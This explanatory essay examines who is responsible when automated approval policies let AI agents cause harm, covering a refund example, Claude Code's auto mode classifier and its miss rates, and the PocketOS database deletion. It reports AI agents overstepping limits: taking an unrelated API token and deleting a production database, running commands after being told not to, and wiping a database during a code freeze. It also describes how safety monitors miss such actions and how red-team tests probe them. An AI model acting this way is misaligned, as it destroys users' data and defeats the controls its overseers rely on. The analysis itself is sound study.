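# Who is responsible when an automated policy approves an AI agent's harmful action

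## The parties, the approval policy and the meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person choosing each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, move files and make payments. Each request an agent makes to a tool is a tool call, such as a request to delete a file or refund an order. Because some tool calls could do damage, companies put an approval policy between the agent and its tools. The policy is a set of rules or a classifier that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, block it or refer it to a person.

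When an approved action does harm, several people and firms have usually contributed to it. Someone wrote the policy, and someone else may have signed it off. One firm built the AI model, another supplied the tool, and the business that deployed the agent gave it access to the money or the files. Often nobody reviewed the action itself before it happened. Lawyers and philosophers have long had ways of deciding who is responsible for a harm with many contributors, but they developed most of them before software could act like this.

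### How an approval policy works

A language model can only request a refund, by producing text that names a tool and gives details such as an order number, an amount and a reason. Other software carries out the request if the approval policy permits it. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, describes a gateway that intercepts every request from an agent and checks it against the customer's policies before the tool runs. The gateway is outside the agent's code, which makes the check harder to bypass if the agent makes a mistake or is manipulated.

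The simplest policies are fixed rules. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let one user, John, process refunds of "$500 or less". The software refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. The same request always gets the same answer, so whoever writes the rule can work out in advance what it will let through. They can still write it incorrectly. AWS's sample code permits only amounts below 500, so John could not refund exactly $500.

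A policy may instead rely on a classifier, a program (usually an AI model) that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. A classifier can take account of context that no rule mentions, but nobody can tell in advance exactly what it will allow.

The remaining option is to queue the action for a person to review. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this process in the company's kit for building agents. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, the software pauses the run and records a pending approval. The developer's application approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from its saved state, possibly much later. However, OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" may give the approval, and its sample code loops through the pending items and approves them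 all.

Companies can combine these, and the distinctions between them are less clear in practice. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a lasting rule for that project. A person who means to approve a single action can therefore create a policy with one keystroke.

"Approver" can therefore mean either the person who signs off a policy or the software that applies it. The person judges a general rule, perhaps months ahead, without a particular action in view. The software allows a specific action at the moment it is requested, and tests only the conditions in the rule. Suppliers do not always distinguish between the two. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of AI coding tools with the terms that users accept. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion,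 but its documentation describes a product that performs this evaluation itself and records the result as an approval.

### An example: 400 refunds overnight

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a refund agent that may issue refunds of up to $500 without asking anyone. The agent uses an outside supplier's lookup tool to check what is wrong with an order. One night the tool malfunctions and reports every order as defective. By morning the agent has issued 400 refunds of $490 each, or $196,000 in total.

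| Party | In the example | Part in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | Operations manager | Wrote the $500 limit, with no cap on the total |
| Approver of the policy | Head of finance | Signed off the limit |
| Approver of each action | Rule engine | Passed all 400 refunds |
| Tool registrant (publisher of a tool in a registry open to agents) | Supplier of the lookup tool | Supplied the false reports |
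| Developer | Firm that built the agent | Built an agent that acted on 400 defect reports in a row |
| Deployer | Retailer | Put the agent to work and gave it access to refunds and to the tool |

All the refunds complied with the policy. The rule engine compared $490 with $500 and could not check whether the goods were really broken. This is normal for rules of this type. AWS publishes a test of its own refund rule in which an agent requests $750 and gives the reason "Defective product". The rule should refuse the request based only on the amount.

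A cap on the total would have helped much more than a lower limit. If the manager had set a cap of $5,000 a night, the engine would have stopped the agent at its eleventh refund, after $4,900 in refunds. Such rules can be written in Dogwood, a newer policy language that InfoQ (2026) described in August, which has operators that count earlier actions or keep a running total. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history covers only a single session, and the customer's own software assigns requests to sessions. If the retailer's system opened a new session for each order, the total would restart from zero 400 times and the cap would not stop any of the refunds.

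### Four meanings of responsibility

People who argue about who was "responsible" for the $196,000 may mean different things by the word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing a harm, having a duty that comes with one's role, deserving blame, and being legally liable, which in a case like this mostly means owing compensation.

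The loosest meaning of responsibility is causing the outcome. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this test the false reports caused the loss, and so did the $500 limit, the agent's handling of the reports and the rule engine's 400 passes. So did the finance head's signature, if the limit could not have taken effect without it. Software can be a cause on this account, and engineers can assign it tasks, but it cannot have duties.

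A person's duties depend on their job. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether the duty was clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the finance head's only task was to confirm that $500 matched the company's existing refund rules, then nobody was assigned to watch the total, and the fault lies largely with whoever divided up the work.

A person deserves blame for a harm only if they were a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, were in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of some standard of care. The operations manager will plead that no one could have known this tool would fail on this night. But the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that it is enough that an official should have known that mistakes of the kind that occurred were probable. A manager who lets software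 pay out money based on outside data should expect the data to be wrong sometimes, so the plea looks weak.

Owing compensation can be separate from the other kinds of responsibility. A company may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though no director did anything wrong, and an employee who deserves considerable blame may never have to pay anything.

### Who can owe compensation

Four legal doctrines often come up in disputes over automated decisions. They are described here as they apply in common law countries such as England and the United States.

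Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. For AI agents, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how carefully a company chose its vendor, tested the agent and maintained human oversight. It also expects the standard to become stricter as industry practice matures.

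Strict product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product, and the claimant doesn't have to prove the producer was careless. A claimant might argue that an agent's design was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. This law developed around physical goods, and mainly around injury and property damage, so it may be of little use to a retailer that has only lost money.

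Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, answer for a wrong that someone else committed. If the operations manager's carelessness had amounted to a legal wrong against a customer, the customer could have sued the retailer. The doctrine requires a wrong by a legal person, so it is hard to apply when the only error is the software's.

Contract liability arises when one party breaks the terms it agreed with another. With rare exceptions, only the parties can enforce the contract. The retailer's best chance of recovering its $196,000 is probably a claim under its contracts with the tool supplier and the developer, but those firms will have tried to disclaim or cap liability for this sort of loss.

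The approval policy may be evidence in such a dispute. Under the law of agency, which was developed for people who act on behalf of others, a principal is bound by what it authorised. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that settings and permission toggles could count as express authority. If so, the retailer would struggle to call the 400 refunds unauthorised, because its own rule permitted each of them.

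The agent is the only party that nobody can sue. A defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an institution that the law treats as a person, such as a company, and software is neither. It owns nothing with which to pay damages and cannot appear in court. Some American states deny AI systems legal personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, with bills pending elsewhere in June 2026. One of those bills, in Ohio, would bar AI systems from owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised the possibility of making AI systems legal persons. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes its concern about "liability gaps", cases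 in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify legal personhood.

Duties that people loosely assign to an agent must therefore belong to somebody else. For example, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the agent is responsible for rejecting false results from a tool, but it also treats the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. In the refund example, this would suggest that the responsibility belongs to the developer.

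### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have identified two reasons why the search for a responsible person may fail. The first, the problem of many hands, is that there are too many candidates. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she listed it alongside three other barriers to accountability: developers dismissing bugs as inevitable, people blaming the computer, and firms owning software while denying liability for it.

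The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) attributes the accidents to several factors, including software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, overconfidence and weak follow-up of earlier reports. Any one of these might have been harmless on its own.

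Thompson thinks individuals can still be responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which the finance head might well offer, because it would also excuse every possible replacement and leave no one responsible. Where individual faults still seem too small for the size of the harm, Thompson would appoint named people to monitor how the organisation works and fix it, so that someone can be blamed next time. At the retailer, someone would be assigned to monitor what the refund policy approves.

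Blame can also concentrate on one person. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but argue that the human nearest to an accident tends to absorb liability that others should share. A clerk who clicks "approve" on hundreds of agent requests a night is in a similar position.

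In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes a different failure, in which no candidate qualifies as responsible. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. Someone who operates a machine as its manual specifies can predict what it will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted that behaviour and the building's owner did not choose it, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

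One reply is that this asks for too much foresight. By Thompson's standard, people who sell or deploy a machine need only anticipate the kind of thing that may go wrong. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls that a different point, though it may be the only one that matters to anyone seeking compensation. The reply seems right for the refund example, because the rule engine did not learn anything and the limit worked as written. The agent's conduct was unpredictable, but a cap on the total would have contained the damage without anyone having to predict that conduct. The reply is less convincing where no reasonable precaution would have limited the damage, and Matthias may have found a real gap in those cases.

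### What a provenance record contains

Assigning responsibility requires knowing what happened. A provenance record is a stored account of what an agent did, on whose instruction, with which tools and under which approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the events such a record should contain: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers of work between agents. For each event, the record should keep the details of the request and the result. It should also include attempts that the policy blocked, since an action that looks acceptable may be a second try after a refusal. The entries should link into a delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which authority for the action passed. Some protection should also stop anyone from editing the entries undetected.

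For the refunds, the retailer would want the lookup tool's answer for each of the 400 orders, the tool's version and publisher, the session each request belonged to, the rule that matched, and the names of the manager who wrote that rule and the finance head who signed it. A bare log of 400 "allow" decisions would show only that the rule engine had applied the $500 limit correctly, and the retailer could not use it against the tool's supplier.

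## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier approves in place of the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reads each risky action and judges whether the user asked for it, whereas the rule engine in the refund example could only compare an amount with a limit set by a manager. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14 the company made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor normally started in auto mode on every plan. Software now approves most of the agent's actions for developers who keep the default setting.

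### How auto mode decides on a tool call

Claude Code first checks each tool call the agent requests against fixed rules. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one permitting every command, because they would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier. Claude Code then allows most actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to websites.

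Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the prose so that it could not influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It removed the tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, which a separate filter scans for. Without the tool results, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

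The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first one stopped.

The block rules are written in ordinary English. At launch, more than twenty rules covered irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security and bypassing review of shared systems. Anthropic has since added many more. The defaults also contain exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. A user's request can lift many of the blocks if it is specific enough. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean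 up the repo" does not.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is available to ask, as can happen in an unattended run, the action does not run and the agent keeps working.

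A few decisions bypass the classifier by default and go to a person. If the agent tries to delete the user's whole home folder in a terminal session, Anthropic gives the user two minutes to answer and treats silence as a refusal.

### One policy, several authors

Anthropic writes and revises most of the policy: the instructions for interpreting actions, the default block rules and the default exceptions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that before version 2.1.203 the defaults blocked every direct push (upload of code) to a project's main branch. Later versions allow most of them. Installing an update can therefore loosen the rules for a user who hasn't changed any settings.

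A company's administrator can add to this, mainly by specifying which code repositories, storage and internet domains the classifier should trust. The administrator can also write extra block rules and exceptions, or turn auto mode off. Individual developers can add entries but can't remove the administrator's. However, Anthropic warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary", because a developer's exception can override an administrator's ordinary block. For a firm prohibition, the administrator needs a deny rule, which applies before the classifier and which no developer can override.

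Users also set policy by talking to the agent. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule and can lose it when condensing a long conversation, so the restriction may stop applying without the user lifting it.

Users can also run a command that has Claude Code draft the environment entries, and sometimes rules, from the project and recent sessions. They accept or discard the draft as a whole, though they can edit it after accepting. A user who skims the draft and accepts it is formally the policy's author, even though the agent's own software wrote it.

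Suppose an administrator describes a storage area as holding test data, and a developer adds an exception that lets the agent clear out test data. Months later a colleague starts keeping customer records there, and the agent deletes them. Anthropic's default would have blocked the mass deletion, but the developer's exception lifted the block, and the administrator's outdated description made the exception apply. Both entries were reasonable when they were written. To establish how the deletion was approved, the company would need the settings from that day and the version of Anthropic's rules then in force.

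### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's reason for replacing the user is that people who have to approve a stream of routine requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a question is rare and interesting enough.

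Many users had also set Claude Code to skip prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a lasting rule that allowed some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass" mode, which skips almost all checks.

People stop reading approval prompts because harmful actions are rare. If 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful, a developer who sees 100 prompts a day will see a harmful one about once every 100 working days. They learn from all the others that approving is fine. Banks have had the same problem with traders who dismiss pop-up warnings.

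### What the launch tests found

At launch Anthropic measured two kinds of error. One was the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked. The other was its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it let through. Anthropic used three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
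| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut needless blocks about twentyfold but more than doubled the miss rate. Anthropic chose not to ship a stricter approver, which users would have found more annoying. That may well have been the right choice, since people switch off tools that interrupt them constantly. But Anthropic still decided, on behalf of everyone who uses the defaults, how much harm to let through.

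The 52 overreaching actions matter most here. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Each time, Claude was trying to help and went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them, a 17% miss rate that Anthropic calls "the honest number". With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

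In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly approved an action, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as permission. This kind of error can complicate deciding who was responsible, because the software treated the action as authorised when the user had never authorised it.

### The study of 1,053 testers

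For the change of default in August, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

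The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, the gap is far too large to be chance. It is harder to tell how well the result carries over to real work. Anthropic sells the product, ran the comparison and wrote it up, and its post doesn't list the commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live system, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

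The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch. In the launch tests, it usually erred by reading too much into something the user had said, and a command swapped in at random would seldom match anything the user had said. That might explain why it missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the real overreaching actions.

The study is good evidence that people who click through a long series of prompts catch very little. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who gets three prompts a day, all about a production database, and reads them properly. Anthropic had conceded this at launch, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

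Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Its staff had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was still optional then, so the people who chose it and the work they gave it may have differed from the rest.

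Two outside firms also tested the system for Anthropic by attacking it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in text that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same generation of models in bypass mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models, and the test is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

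### The Hand test

Negligence law covers whether it is careless to rely on auto mode or to switch it off. A well-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Hand decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

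Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between the burden and the loss that the precaution would actually prevent. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates in the August study, the results would be:

| Who checks the actions | Harmful actions missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| A person | 8.6 |
| The classifier | 1.1 |
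| Both | 1.0 |

Suppose each harmful action costs $10,000 and a developer paid $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt. Reviewing all 100,000 prompts takes about 278 hours and costs about $16,700. It prevents about 1.4 harmful actions, which would have cost about $13,600. By Hand's formula, skipping that review would not be careless.

The classifier prevents 8.9 harmful actions, which would have caused about $89,000 in damage. At the launch error rate, it would also block about 400 harmless actions, and the agent would need one more attempt for most of them. Some accounts are charged for the extra processing. On these figures, the burden is small enough that running the agent with no check looks careless, at least outside an isolated machine where the agent can't damage anything valuable.

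Having a person review every action in addition to the classifier would cost the same $16,700 but prevent only another 0.06 harmful actions on average, avoiding $570 in harm. The extra review would pay for itself only if the average harmful action cost more than about $290,000.

The result is different if the person reviews only the actions that could do enormous damage. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 actions touch production systems, and one of those would destroy $1 million of data. Reading all 100 for a minute each costs $100. Even a reviewer as inattentive as the testers would save about $5,700 on average by catching something the classifier had missed, and a person with few prompts to read should do better. Users can set up this kind of checkpoint with Claude Code's ask rules. A company that let an agent change its production database without one would have trouble justifying it, particularly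 as Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A company that turns auto mode off has to defend whatever it uses instead. Bypass mode is the hardest to justify. A claimant could now challenge even a return to manual approval, which sounds cautious, by citing its published catch rate of 13.6%. The company's best answer would be that its reviewers see few prompts and take them seriously, and it would need records to prove it.

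The test also applies to Anthropic, because it wrote the defaults. The classifier tends to misclassify loose remarks as consent, and Anthropic wrote that it had not found "a fix that doesn't cost more than it gains". This is close to Hand's reasoning. A claimant would want to know how Anthropic calculated the gain, since the losses fall mostly on users and the people whose data they hold.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. They usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and often nobody can estimate P. Unusually, suppliers of AI agents now measure and publish miss rates. Those figures also make it harder to argue that a missed action was unforeseeable.

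### What the terms leave to the user

Anthropic's contracts put most of the risk on the customer, whatever a court might decide about care. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect before auto mode existed, covers users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It makes them responsible for "all Actions", defined as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Users accept that actions may not "operate as you intended" and agree not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. That requirement is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic promotes for long tasks that nobody is watching. The terms also disclaim all warranties and cap Anthropic's liability, as far as the law allows.

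Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses on the Team and Enterprise plans and those that pay for direct access to the models. The terms require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and make it responsible for all activity under its account. This is more reasonable to ask of a company with an administrator and a security team than of someone with a Pro subscription.

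In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation also made users responsible for reviewing proposed commands "before approval". This duty is clear in manual mode, even if few people perform it well. In auto mode, most commands never reach the user for approval, so the user has no chance to review them beforehand. Under Porter and colleagues' test, it is fair to blame a person for failing in a duty only if the duty was achievable.

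None of these terms bind outsiders. A client whose records the agent deletes could try to sue the user or Anthropic for negligence.

### The moral crumple zone

The safety driver in the Uber case fits what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. Blaming the operator, who had little control over what went wrong, protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

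Manual approval in Claude Code fits this description well. In the August study, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. If the sessions had been real, each of them would have been the approver of that action, and their click would have been the evidence. But a mistake made by almost nine in ten paid professionals is a predictable result of asking people too many questions. The firm that designs the prompts is in a much better position to fix this than the people answering them.

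In auto mode, the user doesn't click to approve an action, so there is less evidence against them if it causes harm. Under the contract, the user is still responsible for the action. A user can therefore be held responsible for a deletion that Anthropic's classifier approved under Anthropic's default rules, based on a remark that wasn't consent.

A strong counter-argument is that a user who accepts a default has still chosen it. Anthropic shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, and the user can switch back to manual with one key combination. People who had already chosen another mode keep it unless they agree to change. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users also benefit from auto mode. Anthropic says that, among business customers who adopted it, users ship about 25% more code changes. It seems fair that someone who gains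 from delegating a decision should bear some of the risk.

But this choice is a weak basis for holding the user responsible. The notice appears once in the terminal and links to a long technical page. Bypass mode won't start until the user accepts responsibility in a warning dialog. Anthropic could ask for the same acceptance in auto mode but doesn't. Choosing to delegate approvals is also different from choosing a particular rule, especially one that may change with the next update.

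The argument from choice is most convincing for a company. Its administrator can read the defaults, add deny and ask rules for the systems that matter, and switch auto mode off for everyone. A company that did none of this before giving the agent access to its customers' data has little basis for complaining that Anthropic chose for it. An individual subscriber who pressed nothing and lost a folder of work has a much stronger complaint, but is much less likely to be compensated under the consumer terms.

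## The PocketOS database deletion and the Amazon Kiro outage

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database, the live one those firms depend on, in about nine seconds. The database was on servers rented from Railway, a cloud provider. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

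The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another company's service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete request, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the request deleted them too. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old.

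On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday he reported that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed to ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Its public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explained that the delete request had made the backups look unavailable.

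### Written rules and access rights

The agent had instructions against this sort of action. Cursor gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that accompany every task, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted one rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't requested. The second rule doesn't quite cover a delete request to Railway, because git is a program for tracking versions of code. Still, a human developer who had read both rules would have understood that wiping a storage volume needed permission.

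Nothing enforced that understanding. A system prompt is text the model uses to produce its next action, along with the task, the files it has read and the error it is trying to fix. The model usually follows the rules in the prompt, but they don't prevent it from breaking them. Railway's server checked only whether the token was valid and covered the operation. The token gave access to the whole account, so it covered deleting any volume. The server had no access to PocketOS's rules and no way to tell that PocketOS meant the token for domains.

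The law of agency makes a similar distinction for people. An employee's actual authority is what the employer has told them they may do. Their apparent authority is what the employer has led outsiders to believe they may do, and an outsider who reasonably relies on it can usually hold the employer to what the employee did. If a court treated a token this way, PocketOS could not rely on its private rules against Railway, which saw only a valid token. PocketOS could reply that Railway never made clear how much the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious" which type to pick.

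### Which approval setting was on

Cursor's approval policy applied before the request reached Railway. Crane doesn't mention in the account which setting PocketOS used, so nobody outside the companies can tell who or what approved the command.

Cursor's defaults would probably have stopped it. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, as it stood on May 10, the agent's commands run automatically in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they can read most files but change only those in the project folder and a few temporary ones. The sandbox blocks network access by default. When a user turns it on, the standard list of permitted domains doesn't include Railway's. If the sandbox stops a command, the user can skip it, run it without restrictions, or add it to an allowlist of commands that always run. Assuming the defaults were similar on April 24, there are several ways the deletion could have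 gone through:

| How the command could have run | Approver of the action |
|---|---|
| The sandbox blocked it and someone chose "Run" | That person |
| The allowlist included `curl`, the program that sent the request | Cursor's software, under an exception that a user had saved |
| A user had set network access to "Allow All" | Cursor's software, under a limit that the user had loosened |
| A user had chosen "Run Everything" | Nobody, because the user had switched the check off |
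| The sandbox failed | Nobody, because of a fault in Cursor's software |

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that Crane said there was no request for confirmation, which would rule out the first row. In his own post, however, Crane complained about the lack of confirmation in Railway's API.

Cursor had also described its defaults inconsistently. In May, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that terminal commands need user approval by default, while its page on the terminal described commands running automatically in the sandbox. On the company's forum, one staff member wrote in the thread *Critical incident* that "by default commands require confirmation", while another explained in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* that commands inside the sandbox "do not prompt". Cursor's forum index dates the last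 activity in the second thread to April 23, the day before the deletion. A customer could have read Cursor's security page carefully and still been wrong about whether a person would see each command.

### What each company could have changed

"Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," Crane told critics, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. Removing the key would have prevented the deletion, but he says he didn't know that a token made for domains could delete anything. A nightly copy of the database kept with a different provider would have been a better change, because it would have cut the apparent loss from three months of data to one day, whatever had deleted the volume. PocketOS also had less excuse for lacking this copy than for keeping the key, since Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane quotes that warning himself, though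 he complains that Railway buried it.

The risk from agents was also publicly known. Nine months earlier, Nolan (2025) had reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from Replit, another coding company, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

Cursor could have added an approval prompt that no saved setting can suppress for any command that would delete something on an outside service. Some commands would still get through, because there are endless ways to write them, but this one contained "volumeDelete" in plain text. Cursor knew its existing controls were weak. In October 2025, an earlier version of Cursor's *Agent Security* described the allowlist as a "best effort system" that the company did not consider a security control. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed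 "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a "critical bug".

Cursor has since added a classifier that reviews actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes it as a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor has also added a setting that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project, but its *Run Modes* shows that in August 2026 the default still let the agent read them without asking. The setting would have helped PocketOS only if the token was stored outside the project folder, and Crane doesn't say where it was.

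Anthropic supplied the model and had no control over Cursor's settings or Railway's tokens. It could have trained the model to stop and ask when it lacks the access it needs, rather than look for another credential. It already knew from its launch tests of auto mode that Claude sometimes overreached. Better training would have made the deletion less likely without ruling it out, so this is the least certain of the four changes. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left Anthropic's share for a later post.

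Railway has the weakest excuse. When a customer deleted a volume through its dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The same delay in the API would have reduced the incident to a short outage, and Railway added it within days of the deletion.

Cooper's first response to Crane was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Railway's documentation described this behaviour, and at least one other customer had encountered it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after deleting the wrong volume on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the API command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

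Under the Hand test, the burden of this precaution was small because Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness, but PocketOS could cite the dashboard's delay, which existed before the accident.

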